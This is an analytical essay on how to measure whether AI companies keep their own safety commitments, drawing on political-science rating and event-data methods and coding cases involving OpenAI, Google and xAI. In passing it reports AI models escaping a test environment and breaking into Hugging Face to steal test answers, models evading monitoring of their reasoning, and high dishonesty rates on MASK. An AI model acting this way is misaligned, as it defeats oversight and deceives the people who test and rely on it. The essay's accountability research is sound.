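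The overall grade doesn't measure the gap between policy and practice because it averages domains that cover different things. The risk assessment domain covers tests that companies have carried out, the safety frameworks domain mainly covers what they have written, and the information sharing domain covers what they disclose. One of the 37 indicators records whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Averaging can also hide a gap that the reviewers noticed. The index says that Meta's whistleblowing policy is of reasonable quality but that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. A reviewer who gave more weight to the policy would grade Meta higher than one who gave more weight to its enforcement of the agreement.

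The grades for safety frameworks show that reviewers had a lot of discretion. According to the index, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have not published a framework, and their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still received a D−, while DeepSeek received an F. The reviewers may have had good reasons for this, but a grade for a company's framework should not depend on its home country's rules.

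Mistral, which came last, said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the index penalizes companies that release their models' weights. It argued that its customers can add whatever safety controls they need, and that open models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. This is a fair objection to some indicators, such as the one that assesses whether a provider stops customers from removing safeguards by retraining the model. Preventing that is very hard once customers have the weights. But a company that releases weights can still test its model for dangerous capabilities first and publish a framework, and Mistral got an F in both of those domains.

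### What V-Dem does differently

| | V-Dem | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | About five for each country and year | Seven in total, each grading some of the domains |
| Unit rated | One narrow question | A domain of 4 to 10 indicators |
| Evidence | Whatever each expert knows or finds | Shared sheets from the institute |
| Strictness | Estimated from overlapping cases and vignettes | Averaged across reviewers |
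| Individual ratings | Public, under anonymous IDs | Confidential |
| Raters' names | Kept separate from their ratings | Public |

With the institute's shared evidence sheets, reviewers don't have to rely on memory. The institute also publishes the sheets, so readers can check them. But a mistake or omission in a sheet may mislead all the reviewers in the same way.

Averaging without correcting for strictness does less harm here than it would in V-Dem. Each reviewer grades every company in a domain, so a strict reviewer lowers all nine grades and the ranking should change little. The letter grades are more sensitive to individual reviewers. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If one reviewer had graded OpenAI one full letter higher in one domain, its score would have risen by at least 0.024 (1/(7 reviewers × 6 domains)),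 about enough to restore the C+.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, but that was also the first time since the first edition that it did not return the survey. In the same round, the institute added two indicators, one of them on military use, and Trager joined the panel. Publishing each reviewer's grades under a code would help readers separate the effects of these changes. But with only seven named reviewers, people might guess who gave which grade, so the institute would need the panel's consent.

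Axios also points out that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Those concerns may be justified, but averaging the reviewers' ratings won't remove a bias they all share. V-Dem's corrections wouldn't remove it either, and political scientists have debated whether V-Dem's own ratings have a similar bias.

### Are the experts just getting gloomier?

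In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng compared expert ratings of democracy with factual indicators that require little judgment. Average ratings from V-Dem and from Freedom House, which scores countries' freedom each year, had declined modestly over the previous decade. The factual indicators were mostly flat. Governing parties lost elections about as often as before. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their permitted terms 234 times, tried to evade the limit 60 times and succeeded 34 times, with no clear trend. The evidence on the press was mixed, with more journalists in jail but fewer murdered.

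Little and Meng offer two explanations, which could both be partly true. Leaders may have switched to subtler methods that factual indicators miss, or experts may have become harsher after years of news about democratic decline. V-Dem's model allows for strict experts but assumes that an expert's strictness doesn't change over time. In the earlier example, suppose both raters' thresholds rise by 0.5 while the company stays at 0.5. The strict rater's probability of saying "enforced" falls from 0.31 to 0.16, and the lenient rater's from 0.69 to 0.50. A model that assumes fixed thresholds would estimate that the company had got worse.

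Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues on the V-Dem team replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that if experts had become gloomier in general, scores should have fallen fairly evenly across the world. From 2012 to 2022, however, V-Dem's index of electoral democracy fell clearly in 32 countries, rose clearly in 11, and showed no significant change in more than 100. Gloomier experts might also be expected to lower their old ratings, but fewer than 1.4 percent of experts had changed any of the relevant ratings since 2019, and those who did weren't systematically more negative.

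Knutsen and colleagues also criticized the factual indicators. Coding them often takes judgment. In one elections dataset that Little and Meng used, for example, two coders agreed on 83 percent of cases on average. An indicator can also be objective but useless, such as whether a country has "democratic" in its name. And governments can learn to avoid whatever researchers count. AI companies could similarly publish every report on time while testing less thoroughly.

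Knutsen and colleagues conceded the central technical point, that the model probably can't correct for all the experts on a country becoming stricter together for some years. Little and Meng, in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, welcomed the new tests but noted that none of them directly tests for the kind of bias they had proposed. They also described the differences between the trends as "not especially dramatic". Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues (2024) reached a middle position in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*. They used observable indicators to predict the expert scores and found a decline that started later and was smaller than in some of the original indices.

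### An experiment on 334 experts

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested part of this argument with an experiment. They invited V-Dem's experts to take a short extra survey, and 334 did, about 20 percent of those eligible. Of these, 88 percent thought global democracy had declined over the past decade. Those who were more pessimistic about the world were also more pessimistic about their own countries, but that could be because they generalize from the country they know best.

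To test whether pessimism about the world makes experts pessimistic about their own country, the team randomized the order of the questions. About half of the experts answered the question about global democracy first, which should have put it on their minds. The others began with questions about trends in their own country, in both democracy and restaurant quality. The restaurant question tested whether pessimism spreads to an unrelated subject. The results below are on a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement).

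| Trend in the expert's own country | Own country first | Global question first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

The effect on democracy ratings was too small to distinguish from zero, while the effect on restaurant ratings was small but statistically significant. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that thinking about global decline can make experts more pessimistic about local matters, but not about the subject they know well.

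This is encouraging, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The interval for democracy includes effects larger than the one found for restaurants, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that the two differ. Reminding people of a decline is also a weak treatment when 88 percent of them already believe in it. The survey asked for immediate reactions, whereas V-Dem's experts normally answer specific questions with defined scales. Above all, the experiment compared experts at one moment, so it couldn't show whether the whole group had become stricter over ten years. Five of its six authors had signed the V-Dem reply, although they registered most of their analyses in advance.

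The team also compared the survey answers with how the experts had changed their V-Dem ratings since 2012. These changes were more closely related to experts' views of their own country than to their views of the world. In simulations, replacing the mostly pessimistic group with an equally optimistic one moved the typical change in a rating from −0.03 to 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1. So shared pessimism probably has a small effect on V-Dem. This is much less certain for a panel that grades whole domains of AI safety with no fixed weights.

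### When standards rise

Ratings can also fall because people come to expect more. *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* (Fariss, 2014) argued that this had happened with human rights. The usual scores, which academics derive from annual reports by Amnesty International and the U.S. State Department, had barely changed in 35 years. Fariss attributed this to monitors who look harder for abuse, look in more places and classify more acts as abuse. In the 1960s and early 1970s, for example, Guatemalan state agents frequently made opponents disappear, but Amnesty didn't document the practice until 1976 because it had been focusing on political prisoners. In 1999, the European Court of Human Rights said that it might in future classify as torture some acts it had previously considered less serious.

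To correct for this, Fariss let the thresholds behind the report-based scores change over time. For a stable comparison, he used records of mass killings and other extreme events, which researchers update as new information emerges. With that adjustment, his estimates showed that respect for human rights had improved.

Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, showed how much depended on that choice. They replaced all the data on lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers and got an identical improving trend. When they gave every indicator a similar influence, the improvement vanished. Fariss (2019), in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, replied that the standard changes when monitors write their reports, not when academics code them, and that Cingranelli and Filippov had misunderstood this. Fariss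 may well be right, but the test with random numbers still suggests that the trend reflects mass killings and is little evidence about torture.

Expectations of AI companies are probably rising too. In 2023, publishing any safety framework was unusual. Reviewers now criticize frameworks for lacking numerical thresholds and independent audits. Such criticism is reasonable when rating the quality of a company's safety practices, but not when rating its compliance.

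A panel that grades AI companies could check its consistency by regrading some old evidence. V-Dem does something similar. Since 2020, it has asked new experts on recent years to also rate selected dates going back to 1900, so that they see the present in a longer context. Suppose a panel gave a company 2.3 last year and 1.9 this year, and now gives last year's evidence 2.0. Then 0.3 of the 0.4 drop seems to come from stricter grading and only 0.1 from the company. The reviewers would have to try to ignore what they have learned since, which is difficult. The check would also detect only changes in how they judge evidence. If journalists found more breaches this year because they looked harder, the company's grade could still fall without any change in its conduct.

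### Few companies and few experts

Few people can rate democracy in more than a handful of countries, but a specialist can follow nine AI companies. If every rater judges every company, researchers can compare how strict the raters are without needing bridge coders.

But seven raters and nine companies would produce only 63 ratings per question. On a five-point scale, the full V-Dem model would have to estimate four thresholds and an error size for each rater, plus a level for each company, or 44 quantities. Ten vignettes would add 70 ratings and at most ten more quantities. A simpler model with one strictness value per rater would probably be safer. V-Dem's more basic practices (narrow questions, defined answers, independent ratings and published disagreement) require no statistics and could be adopted immediately.

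Adding experts would help only to a limited extent, because people in a small field read the same reports and talk to the same colleagues, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If five raters make independent errors of size 1, their average has a typical error of 0.45. If half of the variance in each rater's error comes from a shared source, the typical error is 0.77, and adding more raters cannot bring it below 0.71. It would therefore make sense to recruit people with different backgrounds, such as auditors from other industries and security engineers, even if they know less about AI.

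Many of the people who know most about AI companies have worked for them, own their shares, receive their grants or depend on them for access to models. Others work for competitors or for groups that campaign against them. Knutsen and colleagues cite evidence that V-Dem's experts don't favor countries that share their politics. For example, supporters of free markets were no more likely to rate free-market economies as less corrupt. But owning shares in a company gives an expert a stronger reason to skew ratings than agreeing with a government does.

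The Future of Life Institute says it chose its reviewers partly because they had no conflicts of interest. Whether that is true depends on how a conflict is defined. According to the institute's biographies, one reviewer regularly advises industry leaders and another runs an advocacy group for AI regulation, though neither fact shows that their grades were biased. In its survey, the institute asks companies whether their outside evaluators have financial or governance ties to them or a material commercial dependency on them. A rating project could ask its own raters the same questions, publish the answers, and bar people from rating a company in which they have a direct financial stake. For weaker ties, it could publish the results with and without those raters' scores.

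Vignettes won't reveal favoritism, because a rater can judge an invented company fairly and still be generous to a former employer. V-Dem's model won't reliably reveal it either, because it estimates how strict a rater is in general, so special treatment of one company looks like random error.

The model can even make matters worse when only one rater is well informed, because it gives less weight to experts whose ratings diverge from their colleagues'. This is sensible if all the experts have similar information. But suppose four raters rely on a company's published reports and answer 4, while the fifth has learned from staff that the company skipped a major test and answers 2. If this happens repeatedly, the model will treat the fifth rater as unreliable. A panel rating AI policies should therefore ask dissenting raters for their evidence, and let the others revise their ratings after seeing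 it, before applying any formula that discounts dissent.

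## Event records of kept and broken company commitments

A panel's grade sums up a year of a company's conduct, so readers can't see which incidents raised or lowered it. *Event data* list each incident separately, with its date and source, and code it by type, actor and severity. Political scientists have built large event datasets for battles, protests and coups. For AI safety policies, an event would be one occasion when a company had a duty under its own rules and either carried it out or didn't.

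### How researchers build an event dataset

Researchers first need a rule for what counts as an event. *Introducing the UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset* (Sundberg and Melander, 2013) describes a widely used dataset of political violence from Uppsala University. It includes an incident if an organized group used armed force against another group or against civilians and killed at least one person at a specific place and time. Coders work mostly from news reports. They record the parties, date, place and sources, along with low, best and high estimates of deaths. They also record how precisely they know the date and place, so that they don't give a false exact date to a clash reported only as "in early March".

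A dataset that includes only events with a death will leave out a riot in which nobody died. For AI, it would be better to include every occasion on which public evidence suggests that a company was due to fulfill a coded commitment than to include only cases in which the company broke its safety policy. The narrower rule would require coders to reach a verdict before entering a case, and disputed cases might never be included.

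Researchers also need to define what counts as one event. If an event is one commitment by one company on one occasion, a company that releases three models without a required report has three events, and a single release that breaks two clauses counts as two. They also have to decide whether a preview and the full version count as one model. Deciding this before they start counting matters more than which answer they choose.

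Coders should save a copy of every source, since sources change. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the AI Lab Watch blog, xAI's safety report on Grok 4 originally named the UK AI Security Institute as an outside tester. xAI removed the name on August 21 or 22, 2025, without announcing the change, and left the document dated August 20.

Conflict researchers can measure severity in deaths, but AI commitments have no such natural unit. A four-step scale might be enough:

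1. A late or missing document.
2. A missed test or safeguard on a model that probably can't cause severe harm.
3. A missed test or safeguard on a model that the company itself considers dangerous.
4. Any breach that contributed to actual harm.

### A record for AI commitments

Records of AI policy events need some extra fields because the company often disputes whether the event happened. Protest datasets rarely need to record whether the marchers agree that a march took place.

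| Field | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| Clause | The exact words, the document and version in force, and whether the clause is legally binding |
| Trigger | What made the duty apply, and the date or range of dates |
| Conduct | What the company did or failed to do |
| Outcome | Kept, broken, disputed or unobserved |
| Sources | Archived copies, who reported the event first, and whether the evidence comes from the company |
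| Company's reply | Its explanation and the date, or a note that someone asked and got no answer |
| Point of dispute | The facts, the meaning of the clause, or whether the trigger occurred |
| Severity | How much harm the breach could do, judged separately from how clear it is |
| Consequence | A correction, a reworded policy, an investigation or a fine, or none reported |

Policy changes belong in a separate list from violations, because rewriting a promise isn't the same as breaking it. The Midas Project's tracker, Watchtower, covers both, as Gallagher explains. Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause development, for example, was an important change but not a violation.

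### Why kept commitments belong in the record

A tracker that lists only broken commitments will tend to penalize companies with detailed frameworks and frequent releases, because they have more opportunities to break one. Suppose one company has broken three of the 60 commitments that came due, and another has broken two of four. The tracker would show three violations for the first company and two for the second, so the more reliable company would look worse.

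A list of breaches alone can't show what causes them. Every breach might involve a rushed release, but if companies also rushed the releases where they kept their commitments, haste doesn't explain the difference. Coders can avoid this problem by first listing every model release in a period and the commitments each one triggered, and only then checking whether the company kept them.

Kept commitments require evidence too, and they can be hard to code. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year after restructuring, includes an easy case. OpenAI had agreed with California's attorney general that within a year of October 27, 2025, it would add a director who would sit only on its nonprofit board. It appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on September 9, 2026. The review criticizes this as the bare minimum, which may be so, but the commitment should still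 be recorded as kept.

OpenAI's Astra models are a harder case. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt further development of a model with "Critical" cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company determined on August 7 that Astra might have reached that level. The company had also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter security.

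OpenAI may have kept this commitment. If the new security rules met the required standard, it could continue. But the company didn't say that they did, or that it had paused to satisfy the framework, and it gave no dates for the pause. The only evidence is its own account. The outcome is therefore coded as unobserved, with a note that OpenAI reported taking burdensome steps toward compliance. Even a "kept" code wouldn't show that the framework caused the pause, since OpenAI also cited a serious security incident in July.

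A month later, OpenAI abandoned the release of a newer Astra model. Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization." Cancelling a release is expensive, so it is more informative than publishing a report on time. A coder would still need to identify the policy clause that required the cancellation. If there isn't one, the decision counts as overperformance.

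### Four disputed cases

The Midas Project has made the best-known allegations that AI companies broke their own policies. The table codes four of these allegations. Because the group campaigns for stricter oversight, the coding relies on the companies' own documents where relevant.

| Case | Duty at issue | Company's reply | Outcome | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Safeguards against misalignment when using the model internally on a large scale | The duty applies only to models with long-range autonomy | Disputed | Promise to reword the clause |
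| Google, updated Deep Think (February 2026) | New evaluations after a material gain in performance | Old evaluations applied, and Google ran extra ones | Unobserved | None reported |
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 (August 2025) | Dishonesty below 50 percent on a set test | The result isn't a serious concern for a coding model | Broken | None reported |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra (June to September 2026) | Risk tiers and published details of risk assessments | OpenAI is confident that it complies | Disputed | None reported |

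### OpenAI's safeguard clause

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cyber capability. For such models, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment, where a model deceives its developers or works against them, before large-scale internal deployment. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI hadn't put these safeguards in place.

OpenAI replied in a note near the end of its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI also said it had no evidence that the model had this ability.

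In OpenAI's framework, the phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the table column that describes the risk, which mentions long-range autonomy. The next column lists the required safeguards and attaches no such condition. The requirement is therefore unconditional if you read only the list of safeguards, but might be conditional if you read the whole row. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous. However, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed these safeguards as a consequence of High cyber capability and added "probably". This reading is valuable because it predates the dispute, when nobody had yet accused or defended anyone.

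OpenAI's conduct is less disputed. The company acknowledged in the system card that it monitored internal use only after the fact, and that this wouldn't be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment. The coder can therefore record the conduct as largely established and the trigger as disputed.

OpenAI's claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy is also weaker than it appears, because the company had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgment. The same document reported that U.S. government testers had seen the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work. That doesn't prove long-range autonomy, but it makes its absence less certain. OpenAI also applied a different standard of proof to cybersecurity, where it treated the model as High because it couldn't rule that level out. It treated long-range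 autonomy as absent even though it couldn't properly rule that out either.

The most precise date the evidence supports for this event is "by February 5, 2026." OpenAI released the model that day, but the duty concerns internal use, which began earlier.

The Midas Project also alleged that the release violated SB 53. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The legal consequence is therefore unknown rather than none. Fortune, which published the article, later changed the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation, so a coder who had saved only the original headline would have missed OpenAI's reply.

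The same clause came up in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. The models reportedly operated on their own for days. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that OpenAI could no longer use its February defense. The July incident should be a new event linked to the earlier one, because the later models' actions don't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

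Some experts thought the July models had also reached the Critical level. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, reports Johnston's caveat that the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", which the break-in might not have demonstrated. But under the framework, a model can also reach Critical by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal, and this criterion doesn't mention severity levels. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about the threshold but promised a technical report, so the coder should record that response and leave the outcome open.

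### Google's updated Deep Think

On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. It scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework commits the company to running new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance."

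Gallagher reports that the Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for its updated Deep Think. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. Asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these had found no reason to hold the update back. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, and Google published a separate safety report for it. The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model, which would mean that the public had used an unannounced model for seven days.

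The trigger probably occurred. A puzzle test doesn't measure dangerous capabilities, but a score that nearly tripled is hard to describe as anything but a material increase in performance. It is much less clear whether Google broke the commitment, because the quoted clause requires evaluations, not publication. Google may have complied if its second answer is true, but may not have if the extra tests were superficial. Outsiders can't tell, so the right code for this event is "unobserved".

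The record should include both of Google's answers, in the order Google gave them. They don't quite contradict each other, since a company can run tests that it considers unnecessary. But Google gave no hint of any new tests in its first answer, so an entry with only the second would make the company look more forthcoming than it was. The entry should also note that this account comes from the Midas Project alone.

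### xAI's 50 percent limit

The xAI case is the clearest of the four. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 20, 2025, xAI (2025) set its criterion for deployment as a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK." MASK tests a model by asking it a question neutrally and then under pressure to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and then contradicts it. Six days later, xAI reported a rate of 71.9 percent in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025).

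xAI's explanation differs slightly from critics' summaries of it. Gallagher writes that xAI considered the threshold inapplicable to a coding model, but xAI never mentions the threshold in the model card. It says there that it doesn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so the result does "not currently pose serious concerns." This is an argument that the breach is harmless rather than that no breach occurred. xAI also weakened this argument elsewhere in the card by explaining that it ran the test because the model can serve as a general-purpose chat model.

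The record needs separate fields for clarity and severity because a clear breach can be minor. The AI Lab Watch post that criticized the release also argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk, because it mostly measures whether a model will go along with a request to mislead. In one question, the model plays a zoo's marketing assistant and is asked whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The breach would probably score 2 on the four-step scale. The OpenAI case is less clear but potentially more serious.

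A list of violations can leave out relevant results from other releases. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in its catalog of AI models, reports a dishonesty rate of 47 percent for that model with reasoning on and 63 percent with it off. Gallagher doesn't list the 63 percent figure as a breach. She does mention Grok 4.1 Thinking, giving it an "honesty rate" of 49 percent, "just below the threshold". She presumably means dishonesty, but a coder should check xAI's report before entering the figure, because a model that evades a question is neither honest nor dishonest.

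| Release | Dishonesty rate | Outcome under the 50 percent limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | Broken |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning on | 47% | Kept |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning off | 63% | Apparently broken |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49%, if Gallagher means dishonesty | Kept |

xAI kept the commitment in two of four cases if each mode counts separately, or in one of three releases if a release fails when any of its modes fails. Either count is more informative than a single entry for Grok Code Fast 1, which can't show whether the breach was typical.

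The framework set a similar limit for requests about biological and chemical weapons. xAI promised that its models would answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries from a particular internal test. In the Grok Code Fast 1 model card, xAI reported that the model answered none of the harmful requests in its standard refusal test, but it gave no result for the internal test, so whether it kept this commitment is unobserved.

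xAI replaced the policy later. In its framework of June 30, 2026, xAI (2026) describes an overall judgment about whether risks are acceptable, and its sections on loss of control and on accepting risk contain no numerical limit on dishonesty. Nobody could detect the same breach under that wording.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it the framework that SB 53 requires. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For most of them, it defines three tiers of increasing capability.

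The Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law at least three times in 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI assigned no tiers in its safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had published evaluations under that framework, including a Critical rating for Astra in cybersecurity. But according to the Midas Project, the framework includes no assessment for loss of control.

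In Forlini's summary, OpenAI committed to assigning each new model a tier in every category. The text is weaker than that, and the allegation looks different once it is divided into separate duties:

- *Assigning tiers.* OpenAI says that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It could nearly always defend leaving one out, so this duty is close to untestable. Harmful manipulation doesn't even have a table of tiers.
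- *Publishing tiers.* OpenAI doesn't promise to publish the tier it assigns. It may have assigned tiers to all three models and recorded them privately.
- *Publishing details.* OpenAI does promise that when a model launches, it will publish "details of these assessments", either in the system card or elsewhere. This duty is testable, and it includes loss of control, because OpenAI lists that among the risks it currently assesses.

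The allegation is therefore strongest on the last point, though OpenAI has a partial answer even there. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI reports that models of this class could evade monitoring of their written reasoning when testers told them to. Evading such monitoring is part of the definition of Tier 2 for loss of control, so OpenAI did publish some relevant evidence, but it didn't connect that evidence to the tiers. A regulator would have to decide how much information is enough to count as "details".

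The number of alleged violations in the three releases also depends on how they are counted, which matters because SB 53 sets its maximum fine per violation. If the preview and the full version of GPT-5.6 count as one model, there are two alleged violations rather than three. Counting each risk category separately would give many more. Coders should enter one event per duty per release, and publish that rule so that others can recount.

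### Which events go missing

All four cases are public because the companies published documents that someone could compare. Political scientists who build datasets from news reports face the same limitation, and some have measured it by comparing those reports with fuller records.

*Images of Protest* (McCarthy, McPhail and Smith, 1996) compared police records of demonstrations in Washington, D.C., with coverage by two newspapers and three television networks. The outlets covered only a small fraction of the demonstrations, and were much more likely to cover large ones and those on subjects already in the news.

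The bias can also change over time. *State Violence in Guatemala, 1960–1996* (Ball, Kobrak and Spirer, 1999) compared newspapers with testimony and documents that human rights groups had collected. The press reported almost none of the killing in the countryside. The number of abuses it reported fell towards zero in 1981, one of the worst years, so anyone relying on newspapers would have concluded that the violence was ending.

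Missing events distort findings most when their absence is related to what a researcher is studying. In *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (2016), Weidmann compared news-based records of violence in Afghanistan with the military's own records. Attacks were more likely to reach the news in areas with mobile phone coverage, so part of the apparent link between phones and violence came from increased reporting.

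Research on AI companies could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose two companies each break 20 commitments. The first protects whistleblowers well, and half of its breaches become public. The second doesn't protect them well, and only a fifth of its breaches become public. A tracker would list ten breaches for the first company and four for the second, and a researcher might conclude that protecting whistleblowers makes companies less compliant. Researchers can check for this error by repeating the analysis with only the most severe breaches, which are likely to become public anyway. If the difference shrinks or disappears, differences in reporting probably explain much of it.

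A falling count of breaches could mean that companies are keeping more promises or that they are publishing less. Researchers can't tell which from a tracker's entries alone, so they should always show the count alongside a measure of disclosure.

### Estimating the breaches that nobody listed

If two trackers work independently, their overlap contains information about what both have missed. Biologists use this idea to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The method is called *capture-recapture*. If the first tracker lists *n₁* breaches, the second lists *n₂*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

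N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

Suppose one tracker lists 20 breaches and another lists 15, with 10 in common. The second tracker found 10 of the first one's 20, which suggests that it finds about half of all breaches. Since it lists 15, there should be about 30:

N = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the trackers list 25 different breaches (20 + 15 − 10), so about five are missing. With so few matches, chance alone makes the estimate imprecise, and a 95 percent range for the total would run from about 25 to 36.

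Hendrix and Salehyan (2015), in *No News Is Good News*, applied the method to two news agencies' reports of protests, riots and similar events in Africa. They estimated that the agencies together reported about 76 percent of the events and missed far fewer of the most significant ones.

The formula assumes that a breach found by one tracker is no more likely to be found by the other. Copying violates this assumption. Suppose the second tracker adds five breaches it had missed by copying them from the first. Its list grows to 20 and the overlap to 15, so the estimate falls to 26.7 (20 × 20 / 15). If it copies all ten it had missed, its list grows to 25 and the overlap to 20, so the estimate falls to 25. That is also the number of breaches on the two lists combined, so the trackers would appear to have found everything, even though the copying uncovered no new breaches.

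Trackers that read the same company reports and news articles will find the same breaches and miss the same ones, even if they don't copy each other. The Midas Project and AI Lab Watch both recorded the Grok Code Fast 1 breach, which they could do because xAI had published the relevant figure.

Some breaches are also easier to find than others, which has a similar effect. Suppose eight of the ten breaches on both lists are severe, and neither tracker has any other severe ones. The estimate for severe breaches is then 8 (8 × 8 / 8). That leaves 12 minor breaches on one list and 7 on the other, with 2 in common, which gives an estimate of 42 (12 × 7 / 2). The total is now 50 instead of 30. Separate estimates like this would be sensible, though the figure for minor breaches depends on only two matches and could be far off.

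The estimate can also be too high. This happens if one tracker concentrates on American companies and the other on Chinese ones, because they will have few entries in common. It also happens if coders fail to recognize that two differently worded entries describe the same breach. If they miss two of the ten matches, the estimate rises from 30 to 37.5.

Specialists can disagree widely about such estimates. Peru's truth commission had records of about 24,000 people killed or disappeared in the country's internal conflict, and in 2003 it used a form of capture-recapture to estimate a total of about 69,000. Rendon (2019), in *Capturing Correctly*, reanalyzed the data and estimated about 48,000. The lists for AI companies are short and the trackers share most of their sources, so a capture-recapture result is better treated as a rough minimum than as an estimate of the true number.

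No version of the formula can account for breaches that could never appear on any list. If 30 breaches leave public traces and another 30 leave none, two independent trackers would still lead to an estimate of about 30 instead of 60. Many important commitments concern conduct inside companies, such as how thoroughly staff test a model or who can access its weights. Outsiders learned about OpenAI's internal safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex largely because OpenAI chose to describe them.

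SB 53 doesn't remove this limitation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that favors stronger AI rules, points out that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, so the state may miss many of the same breaches as the trackers. Another tracker based on public documents would help very little, but one based on other sources, such as confidential staff reports or the incident reports that companies must file with California's Office of Emergency Services, could reveal breaches that the existing trackers can't find.

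## Government enforcement records

Regulators can find breaches that no tracker could, because they can order a company to hand over documents it has never published. They also leave records, such as budgets, inspections, subpoenas and fines. These show how hard a government tries to enforce a rule, but they don't measure how many companies follow it.

### Where enforcement can stall

A government has to get through several stages before a written rule changes what companies do, and it can stall at any of them.

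| Stage | Indicator | How the indicator can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Authority named | Date on which a named body gains the power to act | The body may have no staff |
| Staff and budget | Technical staff and spending per company covered | Staff may spend their time on other laws |
| Complaints and inspections | Complaints received, and share of companies inspected each year | Outsiders complain only about what they can see |
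| Investigations | Number opened, and typical time to a decision | Agencies may keep them secret |
| Orders or penalties | Number, size and legal basis | Negotiated settlements may go uncounted |
| Penalties collected | Share of the money that companies have paid | Appeals can delay payment for years |
| Conduct changed | Breaches found on a second inspection, compared with the first | The company may have changed for other reasons |

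The ratios between stages show where cases stop. Suppose that in one year a regulator receives 200 complaints, opens 40 investigations and issues ten fines, and companies pay nine of them. It investigates 20 percent of complaints, issues fines in 25 percent of investigations and collects 90 percent of its fines, so better collection would recover only one more fine. A low ratio isn't necessarily a failure, because many of the complaints may be baseless. Researchers should also group cases by the year they began and follow them over time. If the regulator opened 30 of its 40 investigations in December, it has had little time to finish them, and the 25 percent figure may understate how often its investigations lead to fines.

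New York has already reached the second stage, with an enforcement team in place before its law takes effect. In California, the Attorney General must publish an annual report from January 2027 on what employees of AI developers have reported under SB 53, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The information will be anonymized and aggregated, so the report may show whether more employees are coming forward, but probably not which companies they work for.

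### What zero fines can mean

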